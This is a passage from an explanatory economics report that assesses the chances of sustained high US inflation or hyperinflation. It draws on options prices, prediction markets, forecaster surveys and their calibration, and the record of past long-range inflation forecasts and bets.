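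One of these forecasts can soon be scored. In December 2016 the options implied a 2.0 percent chance that US inflation would average more than 4 percent from December 2021 to December 2026. Inflation averaged 4.1 percent over the five years to October 2026, but it will probably average just under 4 percent over the forecast period, because some of the sharpest price rises came before December 2021. Even an average that close to 4 percent would be unlikely if the chance of exceeding it was 2 percent. The same economists' estimates from 2017 options also look too low, but the same burst of inflation affected both results, so they count as roughly one piece of evidence that these markets underestimated the risk.

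A data set from Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2026) gives risk-neutral probabilities for average inflation over the next five and ten years, in half-point steps from −3 to 7 percent, and extends to April 2026. To estimate the chance of slow erosion, a forecaster would add up the ten-year probabilities above 4 percent and multiply the total by about 0.66. A companion data set by Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2022) gives 5y5y probabilities with all three corrections, but its latest version ends in April 2024. Comparing a 2026 figure from the first data set with a 2024 figure from the second would show a large rise in risk even if nothing had changed.

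### How investors react to the Fed

If investors are sure that the Fed will return inflation to 2 percent, an unexpected rate increase should not change their forecast for inflation five to ten years from now. If they are unsure, they infer from the increase that the Fed is tougher than they thought, and they lower the forecast. Kim and Ulate of the San Francisco Fed used this idea to measure how well anchored expectations are.

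One study measured the surprise in each Fed announcement by how much short-term interest rate contracts moved in a 30-minute window around it, and compared that with the one-day change in the 5y5y break-even rate, a measure of long-run expected inflation. From 1999 to June 2026, an unexpected tightening of 1 percentage point lowered long-run expected inflation by 0.34 percentage points. An effect of zero would mean that long-run expectations were perfectly anchored.

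The response was strongest just before the pandemic, reaching −0.89 in the five years ending in 2018 and −0.81 in the ten years ending in 2019. This was probably because inflation had been below target for years and investors had started to doubt that the Fed would raise inflation. The response began moving toward zero in 2020 and has done so strongly over the past three years. Kim and Ulate attribute this to the Fed's 2020 decision to aim for 2 percent inflation on average over time and to its rate increases from March 2022.

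The weaker response may have another cause. Najjar and Shapiro (2026) found in *When Is Monetary Policy Transmission Strongest?* that Fed surprises affect long-term interest rates mainly when strong demand is driving inflation. Much of the inflation since 2021 has come from supply problems such as tariffs and energy costs. Break-even rates may respond less for the same reason, even if the Fed's credibility hasn't changed.

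A response of zero would also be expected if investors were certain the Fed would tolerate 4 percent inflation, since one rate increase wouldn't change their minds. Ten-year expectations near 2.5 percent make this unlikely. But the measure follows the average forecast, so it could miss a growing fear of extreme inflation, as the 5y5y swap rate did in 2021–22. The data also end in June 2026, before bond yields jumped in July and the Treasury increased its buybacks in August. The test is modest evidence for a lower probability of slow erosion.

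### Why options say almost nothing about hyperinflation

Inflation options have strikes from −2 to 6 percent a year. A ten-year option with a 6 percent strike pays out whether inflation averages 7 percent or prices rise a thousandfold, and there is no higher strike to separate the two.

The price of that option doesn't show whether buyers see a small chance of hyperinflation or a larger chance of moderately high inflation. For an option on $1, the payout is worth about 9 cents in today's purchasing power if inflation averages 7 percent for ten years. After a hyperinflation it is worth nearly $1, because the dollar payout rises almost in line with prices. A 0.3 percent chance of hyperinflation therefore adds about 0.3 cents to the option's value, as does a 3.3 percent chance of 7 percent inflation.

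The buyer also receives the payout of nearly $1 only if the seller pays in full and on time. Most sellers are banks and dealers, whose other assets are largely promises of fixed amounts of dollars. Many would fail in a hyperinflation. Those that survived might pay late, and the payout would then lose much of its value, as late taxes do. Buyers who expect this will pay less for protection, so the option price understates the risk.

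Hilscher and colleagues found no sign that the danger of default affected prices much for most of their sample. That is a reason to trust the prices for inflation of 4 or 5 percent, which banks can survive, but little reason to trust them for an outcome in which the banking system might stop working.

Thin trading is a problem even for options on moderate inflation. Investors arrange these options privately with dealers, and by some accounts trading between US dealers has almost disappeared since 2021. Other accounts describe strong demand from clients who want protection against high inflation, which could raise prices without any change in the risk. Hilscher and colleagues therefore use monthly data and rely on trends over many months. Their 90 percent confidence bands are 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points wide in recent years, so a change from 3 to 4 percent in a single month means very little.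 The bands allow for errors in estimating the corrections, but not for poor price data or a wrong model.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 19 cents implies a probability of roughly 19 percent. Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, and Polymarket, where traders pay in a digital currency tied to the dollar, both list contracts on US inflation. Most concern the next monthly figure or inflation in the current calendar year. Neither exchange has an active market in average inflation over ten years, which a long-range forecaster needs.

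These contracts need no Breeden–Litzenberger calculation because each one already pays $1 if inflation is above a threshold. Octagon AI's *Inflation in Apr 2026 (CPI YoY)* covered a group of contracts that expired on May 12, 2026, with thresholds from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. One of its two series gave an 84 percent chance of inflation above 3.4 percent and a 19 percent chance of inflation above 3.8 percent. Subtracting the second from the first gives a 65 percent chance of inflation above 3.4 percent but no higher than 3.8 percent.

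The same series gives inconsistent probabilities in the tail, with a 5 percent chance of inflation above 3.9 percent and a 9 percent chance of inflation above 4.0 percent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, since any figure above 4.0 is also above 3.9. If those were prices at which people could trade, someone could bet 5 cents on inflation above 3.9 percent and 91 cents against inflation above 4.0 percent. At least one bet would always win and pay $1, for a profit of at least 4 cents. Such gaps can last because few people trade these contracts, the latest price may be hours or days old, and nobody has much reason to correct an error for a few cents.

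Because a bet ties up money until the contract settles, prices can be less accurate as probabilities when a contract has a long time to run. Suppose everyone knows that an event has a 1 percent chance, but the contract trades at 3 cents. A trader can bet against the event by paying 97 cents now for a 99 percent chance of $1 later. If the contract settles in a year, the expected return is about 2.1 percent. A savings account that pays 4 percent is better, so the trader doesn't bet and the price stays at 3 cents.

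The table shows how high the price must be before betting against an event with a 1 percent chance earns more than saving at 4 percent. The last column includes a fee per contract of 7 percent × price × (1 − price), a formula that Kalshi has used.

| Time until the contract settles | Lowest price worth betting against, no fee | With fee |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.3 cents | 1.4 cents |
| One year | 4.8 cents | 5.1 cents |
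| Ten years | 33.1 cents | 34.7 cents |

A ten-year contract on a 1 percent event could therefore trade at 1 cent or at 30 cents, and informed traders would have no reason to sell at either price. They would pay no more than about 0.7 cents for it, so between 0.7 and 33 cents the price would depend on how many enthusiasts and worried savers wanted to buy.

An exchange can remove most of this error by paying interest on the money behind open bets, as Kalshi has done. The fee matters less for long contracts but can be large relative to the price of a very cheap one. At a price of 1 cent, a buyer of 100 contracts pays $1 plus a fee of 7 cents. If the exchange rounds fees up to the next cent, a buyer of one contract pays 1 cent for it and another cent in fees. Where prices move in whole cents, the market can't show the difference between a probability of 0.3 percent and one of 1 percent, the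 range that matters for US hyperinflation.

Another flaw in a contract on US hyperinflation is that it would pay in dollars. If it paid out after prices had risen tenfold, each $1 would buy only what 10 cents had bought at the start. A buyer who put the chance at 1 percent would therefore pay only about a tenth of a cent, even before allowing for interest. The loss would be much smaller for a hyperinflation that began and ended within a month or two. Correcting for inflation adds about a quarter to the ten-year option probabilities, but in the tenfold case it would mean multiplying the contract's price by ten, and nobody could know the right multiple in advance.

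## Surveys, forecasting platforms and their calibration

Surveys of forecasters avoid several of the problems with market prices. A respondent who gives 4 percent inflation a one-in-twenty chance has stated a probability that needs no correction for interest, fees or investors' dislike of risk. But respondents lose no money if they are wrong, and their record suggests that many of them are overconfident.

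### How the surveys collect probabilities

The Philadelphia Fed runs the main US survey, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, every quarter. Its panelists forecast the economy for a living, mostly at banks, consultancies and universities. The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a survey of the same name for the euro area. Both surveys ask for a best guess and for the probability that the outcome will fall in each of several ranges, or bins. For core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the Philadelphia Fed uses ten bins, most of them half a percentage point wide. The lowest covers any fall in prices, and the highest covers 4 percent or more.

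Each forecaster's probabilities add up to 100 percent. The survey staff then average the answers bin by bin, with equal weight for everyone. Here are three invented forecasters, with fewer bins than the real surveys use:

| Forecaster | Under 2% | 2% to under 3% | 3% to under 4% | 4% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 40% | 40% | 15% |
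| Average | 12% | 57% | 25% | 7% |

Forecaster C accounts for three quarters of the average in the top bin, but readers can't tell this from the published average. If 32 forecasters put an average of 2 percent in the top bin, they may broadly agree that the risk is small, with each assigning 2 percent, or a worried minority of two may have assigned 32 percent each while the rest assigned nothing.

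Averaging also produces a wider distribution than the typical forecaster's, because forecasters disagree about the center. The variance of the average distribution (the square of its standard deviation, a measure of spread) equals the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their centers. Suppose half the panel centers on 2 percent and half on 3 percent, and each forecaster's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average individual variance and the variance of the centers are both 0.25, so the average distribution has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 points.

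The bins aren't very well suited to estimating the odds of slow currency erosion. The Philadelphia Fed collects them for core inflation in the current and following year, but collects only a best guess for inflation over the next ten years. The ECB collects bins for a single year about five years ahead, currently 2031. So neither survey gives the probability that inflation will average 4 percent for a decade. For hyperinflation, the bins have the same flaw as inflation options, since the top bin has no upper limit.

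### What professional forecasters expect

In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecast for consumer price inflation was 2.30 percent a year from 2026 to 2035. The median for the first five of those years was 2.60 percent, which implies about 2.0 percent for the last five. The same calculation gives about 1.9 percent on the index the Fed targets, so the panel evidently expects the Fed to meet its goal.

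Those ten years include 2026, for which the panel expected prices to rise 3.6 percent. The other nine average about 2.2 percent, which is the better figure for a decade that starts in October 2026.

This year's rise in inflation has barely affected the long-run forecasts. In the second quarter, the panel raised its forecast for 2026 from 2.6 to 3.5 percent, while the ten-year forecast published by the Philadelphia Fed was 2.40 percent. An extra 0.9 percentage points in one year adds only 0.09 points to a ten-year average, so forecasters who thought the shock was temporary had little reason to change the longer forecast. By the third quarter, the panel had lowered its ten-year forecast. It had also raised the probability of core inflation of 3 percent or more in 2026, but hardly changed its probabilities for 2027.

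European forecasters have reacted in much the same way. trend.at's *EZB hebt Inflationsprognose auf 3,0 Prozent an* (2026) reported that forecasters in the ECB's fourth-quarter survey raised their inflation forecasts from 2.7 to 3.0 percent for 2026 and from 2.2 to 2.6 percent for 2027. They still expected 2.0 percent in 2028.

In its third-quarter survey, the ECB (2026) reported an average inflation forecast of 2.0 percent for 2031. About 65 percent of respondents answered exactly 2.0 percent, up from about 55 percent three months earlier. The ECB treats this as a sign that expectations are firmly anchored, but the same pattern would appear if many respondents wrote down the ECB's target. The target may be a sensible forecast when a central bank has a good record, though many respondents copying it would provide little more evidence than one.

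A best guess also doesn't show whether a forecaster sees more risk on one side. A forecaster may answer 2.0 percent but assign probabilities to the bins that average 2.3 percent, because high inflation seems more likely than very low inflation. The ECB checks for this by subtracting each best guess from the mean of the same person's bins. It also asked respondents directly, and 43 percent saw a greater risk of inflation above their forecast for 2026, while 92 percent saw the risks for 2031 as balanced.

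### Households and business economists

Households expect more inflation than professionals do. In October, euro-area consumers expected prices to rise 3.5 percent over the next year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says euro zone inflation expectations rise in October* (2026).

| Group | Survey date | Shorter term | Longer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US professional forecasters | Third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% in 2027 | 2.3% a year, 2026–35 |
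| Euro-area professional forecasters | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2.6% in 2027 | 2.0% in 2031 (third-quarter survey) |
| Euro-area households | October 2026 | 3.5% over the next year | 2.5% five years ahead |

Part of the gap comes from how households perceive current inflation. They thought prices had risen 4.1 percent over the past year, about a point more than professionals expected for 2026. People who overstate current inflation by a point will probably overstate future inflation too, so changes in household forecasts are more informative than their level. The households' 2.5 percent forecast for five years ahead is therefore weak evidence that the ECB will miss its target.

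The New York Fed asks American households to assign probabilities to ranges of inflation, as the professional surveys do, and its top range starts at 12 percent. It fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and reports the median. The New York Fed's *Inflation Expectations Stable; Labor Market Expectations Mixed* found little change in households' expectations. Stable expectations are mildly reassuring while inflation is well above target, because people who had lost faith in the Fed would be raising their forecasts.

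Business economists are more worried about inflation than the professional panel. The *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) from the National Association for Business Economics (NABE) polled 151 members in early September, shortly before the Fed raised interest rates. Forty-five percent thought inflation would not reach 2 percent until the second half of 2028 or later. Another 22 percent expected it to do so in the second half of 2027, and a similar share in the first half of 2028. Forty-nine percent called monetary policy too stimulative, up from 11 percent in February, and 71 percent said the same of taxes and spending.

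These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every economist saw a 55 percent chance that inflation would stay above 2 percent until late 2028, all of them might give that answer, and the reported share would be 100 percent. The survey also covers much less than ten years. Inflation could take until 2029 to reach the target and still average 2.5 percent over the decade.

The answers about the Fed's independence bear more directly on slow erosion. In September, 29 percent of NABE members were very concerned that political interference would compromise the Fed in the next few years, down from 49 percent in February. Another 40 percent were somewhat concerned, so more than two thirds still worried to some degree. A forecaster who raised the odds of fiscal dominance early in the year should probably have lowered them a little by the autumn, especially after the Fed raised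 rates.

### Forecasting platforms

Platforms such as Metaculus can fill some of the gaps that surveys leave, because anyone can propose a question about average inflation over ten years or a single month of hyperinflation. Metaculus accepts probabilities as low as 0.1 percent, so a forecaster can distinguish a 0.3 percent chance from a 1 percent chance.

An aggregate forecast depends on the number of forecasters and how the platform combines their answers. If 25 of 40 people put the chance of US hyperinflation at 0.1 percent and the other 15 put it at 5 percent, the median is 0.1 percent but the mean is 1.9 percent. Metaculus displays a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, while the professional surveys average the probabilities respondents give each bin, so their figures can differ by a factor of ten or more even when the individual forecasts are the same. Adding forecasters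 reduces the effect of a few careless answers, but it doesn't help if everyone has read the same news and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

People who forecast inflation for 2036 will wait ten years for a score, so they have little reason to revisit an old answer when conditions change. A platform's published calibration also comes from questions that have closed, most of which lasted months or a few years, so nobody can yet check whether the same forecasters forecast accurately over decades.

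Shorter-term questions are easier to check. Each year, forecasters could estimate the next year's inflation, the chance that the Fed's target will change and the chance that Congress will limit the Fed's independence. Their answers could be scored within months. The answers wouldn't produce a ten-year probability by themselves, but the scores would show whose ten-year forecasts deserve attention.

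### How often professional forecasters are right

The professional surveys have a much longer record, and several studies have found that their forecasters were overconfident. In 16,559 forecasts from the US survey, Sandy Campbell and Don Moore found that forecasters were 53 percent confident on average but correct only 23 percent of the time.

That result depends on what "correct" means for a forecast spread over ten bins. The natural test is whether the outcome fell in the bin to which the forecaster gave the highest probability. This test is fair even though it counts trivial misses as wrong, such as inflation of 2.6 percent when the forecaster put 53 percent on 2.0 to 2.4 percent, because the forecaster knew how narrow the bin was when choosing that probability. For a bell-shaped distribution centered on the favored bin, a hit rate of 23 percent means that the true spread was about 2.5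 times the stated one.

The result is also less certain than the large number of forecasts suggests, because the forecasts are not independent. Dozens of people forecast the same year's growth or inflation.

In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed, Federico Bassetti and Roberto Casarin used each forecaster's whole distribution instead of one bin. They estimated the variance implied by each person's answers about output growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022, then divided the squared forecast error by that variance. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.5 points and misses by 1 point, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. A single ratio means little, but a well-calibrated group of forecasters should average about 1.

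At horizons of one to two years, the average ratio was between 2 and 4. The square root of that ratio shows that errors were about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters' stated spread. At horizons under a year, the ratio was below 1, so forecasters were slightly too cautious. Forecasters seem to understand how much they can learn from the data already available for the current year, but underestimate how much can change after that.

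The evidence of overconfidence is weaker for inflation than for growth. At every horizon, the 90 percent interval for the inflation ratio included 1, so the data are consistent with inflation forecasters being well calibrated. The pattern held when Del Negro left out the pandemic. However, the estimated degree of overconfidence varied with the period and depended heavily on the method of turning bins into a variance.

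Forecasters also failed to widen their distributions when they most needed to. Liberty Street Economics shows that between 2020 and 2022 they sharply raised their forecasts for next year's inflation, but their stated uncertainty about it hardly rose. A correction based on average overconfidence would therefore have been too small in those years. Individual forecasters also differ greatly in how much uncertainty they state. For output growth, some consistently give a standard deviation below 1 percentage point, while others give more than 2.

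Forecasters' most serious error is to give zero probability to something that then happens. Geoff Kenny, Thomas Kostka and Federico Masera found in the ECB's survey that inflation and growth sometimes landed in ranges to which respondents had given zero probability. Under the log score, no later success can make up for one such error. Averaging forecasts helps because a single nonzero forecast keeps the average above zero. If 31 forecasters give a range zero probability and one gives it 3 percent, the average is about 0.1 percent.

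### Errors that last for years

The US survey has included ten-year inflation forecasts only since 1991. The table compares approximate median forecasts with the average rise in consumer prices that followed.

| Ten years ending | Forecast at the start | Actual average | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5 points too high |
| December 2011 | 2.5% | 2.5% | about right |
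| December 2021 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.4 points too high |
| December 2026 (data to October) | 2.2% | 3.5% | 1.3 points too low |

Forecasters in 1991 remembered the 1970s and 1980s and expected more inflation than they got. By 2016, forecasters had seen two decades of low inflation and expected it to continue. Both times they gave too much weight to the recent past, though with only two cases this could easily be a coincidence.

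Fisher, Melosi and Rast (2025), in *Long-Run Inflation Expectations*, found that individual forecasters overreact to news and then repeat the same error for years. For example, a forecaster might raise a ten-year forecast from 2.3 to 2.7 percent after alarming news, and inflation might then average 2.4 percent. The forecaster was right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. If revisions in either direction usually go too far, the errors are predictable and a better forecaster could avoid them.

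Some repetition of errors is unavoidable. Two ten-year forecasts made three months apart share 39 of their 40 quarters, so if one turns out too low, the other almost certainly will too. But the study also uses a model in which forecasters estimate the underlying trend in inflation from the latest inflation figures, public news and their own private judgment. The data clearly rejected a version in which they use this information rationally.

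In the version of the model that fitted the data, almost every forecaster had two biases. They trusted their private judgment too much, which explains the overreaction. They also underestimated how long shared news could mislead them, which explains the lasting errors. For example, a central bank's promises could keep the whole panel's forecasts too low for years. The model makes the strong assumption that all forecasters agree on how inflation behaves, but a simpler statistical test gave similar results.

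Fisher and colleagues found that a temporary rise in inflation hardly changes long-run forecasts, so the overreaction is not to inflation itself. Their finding fits the steady ten-year forecasts of 2026. In late 2022, average long-run forecasts stayed at the Fed's target although the underlying trend in inflation was higher. They attribute this gap to a persistent downward bias that may reflect the Fed's reputation. If the same bias is present now, the 2.3 percent forecast partly reflects how much forecasters trust the Fed. That trust can itself hold inflation down by restraining wages and prices, but it could disappear quickly.

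This record is too short to show whether forecasters judge extreme outcomes well. Only about three separate decades have passed since 1991, and inflation averaged less than 4 percent in each. If the chance of a decade averaging 4 percent or more were 2 percent, three decades would pass without one 94 percent of the time. If the chance were 15 percent, this would still happen 61 percent of the time, so the record is only weak evidence against the higher figure.

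### Correcting a survey for overconfidence

The simplest correction keeps the center of the distribution and widens its spread. Suppose a survey centers on 2.3 percent inflation and gives a 2 percent chance of inflation at 4 percent or more. In a normal distribution, the top 2 percent begins 2.05 standard deviations above the center. Here that distance is 1.7 points, so the survey's implied standard deviation is 1.7 / 2.05, or 0.83 points.

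If errors are twice the stated spread, the standard deviation should be 1.66 points. The 4 percent threshold is then 1.02 standard deviations above the center, and the chance of exceeding it is about 15 percent.

| Squared errors relative to stated variance | Multiply the spread by | A 2% tail becomes | A 10% tail becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (well calibrated) | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 7% | 18% |
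| 4 | 2 | 15% | 26% |

A modest error in a forecast's spread causes a large error in the probabilities of tail outcomes and a smaller one in the middle of the distribution. A range meant to contain the result 90 percent of the time would contain it about 76 percent of the time if the spread should have been 1.4 times as wide, and about 59 percent of the time if it should have been twice as wide.

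Applying the full correction to a published average distribution would widen it too much, because Del Negro's ratios describe individual forecasters, whose distributions are narrower than the average one. Suppose forecasters state a standard deviation of 0.5 points, typically miss by 1 point, and have centers that differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The average distribution then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. The average forecast is also slightly more accurate than the typical individual's, with a squared error of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The right multiplier is therefore the square root of 0.91 / 0.34, which is about 1.6 instead of 2, and the 2 percent tail becomes about 10 percent.

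Inflation forecasters may need no correction. Someone who thinks multipliers of 1, 1.4 and 2 are equally likely should average the three tail probabilities, which gives about 8 percent. Averaging the multipliers first would give a slightly lower figure, because the tail probability grows faster than the spread.

All of this applies to forecasts one or two years ahead. For a ten-year average, the past errors of ten-year forecasts are a more direct guide. The four errors since 1991 have a root-mean-square of about 1 percentage point. A normal distribution centered on 2.2 percent with that standard deviation gives a 3.6 percent chance of slow erosion. Because four errors are a poor basis for estimating a spread, a distribution with fatter tails is more suitable, and Student's t with four degrees of freedom gives about 7 percent. Even that gives the forecasters too much credit, because the last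 two decades in the table overlap by five years, so the four errors provide less evidence than four independent ones would.

The probability of slow erosion based on the surveys is therefore roughly 4 to 8 percent, at or below the low end of the estimates from option prices and the historical record. This estimate is less certain than its narrow range implies, because it depends as much on the center of the distribution as on the spread. If the panel's forecast is half a percentage point too low, which is plausible given its recent record, the same two calculations give about 10 and 13 percent.

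The stretching method does not work for hyperinflation. Doubling the spread would raise a 0.3 percent chance to more than 8 percent, which no historical record for rich democracies supports. Hyperinflation has its own causes and is not just an unusually large version of an ordinary forecasting error. A forecaster should therefore stretch only the distribution for ordinary inflation and estimate the chance of hyperinflation separately, from its base rate and causes.

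## How past long-range predictions turned out

Nobody has a long, scored record of forecasts about hyperinflation or slow currency erosion. The best evidence on whether people can predict events ten years ahead comes from international politics. The evidence on monetary forecasts consists mostly of famous warnings and a few bets.

### Forecasts of nuclear weapons and borders

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated non-specialists for the probabilities of events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The participants in both years judged how likely each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power. Those in 1997 also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts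 of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The benchmark's probability for every case is the frequency observed afterwards, which no one could have known at the time.

| Forecast | How often it happened | Benchmark | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
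| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores worsen with time partly because the events become more common and therefore harder to predict. Comparing each score with its benchmark adjusts for this. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was still only half the benchmark. On borders, specialists did no better than non-specialists, and both groups' advantage over the benchmark shrank from about a third at ten years to about an eighth at 25 years.

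The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and Tetlock and colleagues counted five successes because two of these countries appeared in both years' questions. Respondents spent roughly a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points. About 65 percent of answers were zero, so the study can't show whether anyone could tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one.

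These results apply only partly to monetary forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving events that happen in roughly 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. Slow currency erosion, at 10 to 20 percent a decade, is close to that range, but US hyperinflation is much rarer. Nuclear specialists could see which governments had weapons programs and which had given them up. A large public debt is just as visible, but it is far less useful for predicting what a central bank will do. In Tetlock's earlier work on shorter forecasts, specialists had trouble beating simple extrapolation for economic indicators, so the border results are probably a better guide here than the nuclear results.

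Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at the 25-year horizon, where much of the disagreement seems to have been random error.

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which, like US hyperinflation, has no cases in the comparable record. Nuclear specialists gave it an average chance of 5 percent over ten years, and the others gave it 13 percent. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the others would have scored better, with an average log penalty of 2.63 against the specialists' 3.21, even though both groups' reasoning would have been the same.

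### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Luke Muehlhauser searched other fields for studies of predictions made at least ten years ahead, on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that relies on long-range forecasts. He also commissioned a new study, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them.

Some past forecasts were worded too vaguely to check. In 1964, a forecaster predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but "reliable" has no clear test. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to check, since the actual level was about 369. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967, a forecaster predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two population sources that researchers found disagreed substantially.

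Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser rarely found a simple benchmark to compare them with, or any sign that the forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts.

In 1984 The Economist collected a set of ten-year economic forecasts, which it later checked. According to City AM's *Prophets and loss*, they were awful on average. London dustmen tied with company chairmen for first place, and finance ministers came last. Each group had only four people, so the ranking is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

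### The 2010 letter to Ben Bernanke

In November 2010, 24 economists, investors and writers asked Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, to abandon a new round of quantitative easing (Manhattan Institute, *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*). They wrote that the asset purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation", would distort financial markets and would not raise employment. They gave no inflation rate, date or probability.

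Consumer prices rose by about 1.8 percent a year over the next ten years. When reporters called the signers four years into that period, everyone who commented stood by the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014). The historian Niall Ferguson noted that the letter used the word "risk" and gave no date. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, said clever forecasters never give both a number and a date. He then predicted that core inflation would pass 2 percent at some point. It did so by early 2016, but the rate of 2.2 percent was too low to count as debasement.

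A decade without high inflation makes a large risk less believable, though Ferguson is right that it doesn't refute the risk. Suppose a reader in 2010 thought the chance of high inflation over the next decade was equally likely to be 70 percent or 5 percent. After ten years without it, that reader should give the 70 percent estimate about a one in four chance of being right.

James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, replied that there was plenty of inflation, but on Wall Street rather than at the checkout. Share prices did rise enough to easily pass the test for persistent asset inflation, with the S&P 500 averaging about 180 percent more in the year to October 2020 than in the year to October 2010. The signers would have been right if they had forecast asset inflation, but they had named currency debasement, which is a different outcome. Higher profits also helped to raise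 share prices.

The inflation of 2021–22 doesn't show that the letter was right either, because an undated warning of high inflation will eventually come true in almost any country. That inflation came more than ten years after the letter, following a pandemic, a burst of government spending and a new round of bond purchases.

In May 2009 the investor Marc Faber told Bloomberg Television that he was "100 percent sure" the United States would go into hyperinflation, as CJR, a magazine about journalism, reported at the time. The version in Credit Writedowns' *Hyperinflation in the USA* (2010) adds the words "Not tomorrow". Faber gave a probability but no deadline, so although hyperinflation hasn't happened in the seventeen years since, he can still say it will. If he had set a ten-year deadline, his forecast would have received an infinite penalty under the log score.

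### Robert Murphy's lost bets

Robert Murphy is an economist of the Austrian school, which blames booms and busts on easy money. In December 2009 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan $100 that consumer prices would rise at least 10 percent in some 12-month period by January 2016. He also bet David Henderson $500 that this would happen by January 2013 (Murphy 2011, *Update on My Inflation Bets*). Because the stakes were equal, he must have thought the chance was about 50 percent or more, unless he was betting for publicity.

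Murphy lost both bets. Caplan calculated in Econlib's *I Win My Inflation Bet with Robert Murphy* that prices rose a total of 9.5 percent from January 2010 to November 2015. To win, Murphy needed prices to rise by more than that in a single year.

Murphy admitted the error in *"Reason" Symposium on Predictions of Price Inflation*, a post on his blog, Consulting by RPM. He had expected investors to foresee a surge in the money supply and start spending, which would bring on the inflation. Instead, people went on expecting low inflation, and banks left their reserves at the Fed, which paid them 0.25 percent. A reader gave a good reason to doubt that the interest explained the banks' behavior. Japanese banks had also held on to most of the new reserves they received in the early 2000s, when the Bank of Japan paid no interest on them. Murphy still expected a "day of price inflation reckoning"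 but said he could not tell when, so this version of his forecast cannot be proved wrong.

Caplan had relied on the prices of inflation-protected bonds, and he offered the same bet for another six years. He would have won again, but by a smaller margin. Inflation reached 7.5 percent in January 2022, when the second bet would have ended, and peaked at 9.1 percent that June. Caplan would have lost the second bet if the threshold had been 5 percent, even though the bond prices he relied on would have been the same.

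DeLong's *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (2014) describes another bet, at much longer odds, in which the economics writer Noah Smith risked one pizza dinner to win the value of 50. Smith would win if core inflation passed 5 percent between July 2012 and July 2015 while unemployment averaged at least 6 percent. He needed only a 2 percent chance of winning to break even, and under the terms, the bet was not an endorsement of the forecast. Core inflation never came close to 5 percent. In Equitable Growth's *Is U.S. at Immediate Risk of Becoming “Argentina”?* (2014), DeLong wrote that Smith should have demanded odds about ten times longer, which implies a chance of roughly 0.2 percent.

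### Srinivasan's bitcoin bet

In March 2023, after several US banks failed, a Twitter user known as James Medlock offered to bet anyone $1 million that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, accepted. Quartz reported that the bet was technically about bitcoin, which Srinivasan expected to reach $1 million within 90 days as the dollar collapsed. He put up $1 million against one bitcoin, then worth about $27,000 according to The Daily Hodl's *Balaji Srinivasan Pays Out $1,500,000 To Close Bitcoin Bet* (2023).

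For Srinivasan to win, Bitcoin had to rise 37-fold in three months. If its price had only kept pace with consumer prices, that would have required inflation of about 230 percent a month. Inflation of 50 percent a month, which is enough to count as hyperinflation, would have raised Bitcoin to only $91,000, so Srinivasan would have lost even with hyperinflation.

The probability he was claiming is hard to infer because it depends on how much consumer prices would have risen if he won. He risked $1 million to win a bitcoin that would then be worth $1 million, which is an even bet if consumer prices stayed the same. If they had risen 37-fold along with bitcoin, his winnings would have bought only what $27,000 bought in March, and he would have needed to be about 97 percent sure of winning to break even.

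Srinivasan probably believed neither figure. Someone who expected bitcoin to reach $1 million could have used the stake to buy 37 bitcoins and made $36 million. He conceded in early May and paid $1.5 million, with $500,000 going to Medlock and the rest to a charity and a bitcoin research center, according to The Block's *Balaji loses $1 million bitcoin bet as U.S. dollar fails to collapse*. He described the money as the price of a "provably costly signal" that something was wrong with the economy.

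US consumer prices rose 3 percent in the year to June 2023. Bitcoin passed $100,000 in December 2024 with no sign of hyperinflation, so its price is a poor substitute for a price index.

### Paying a winner in a failed currency

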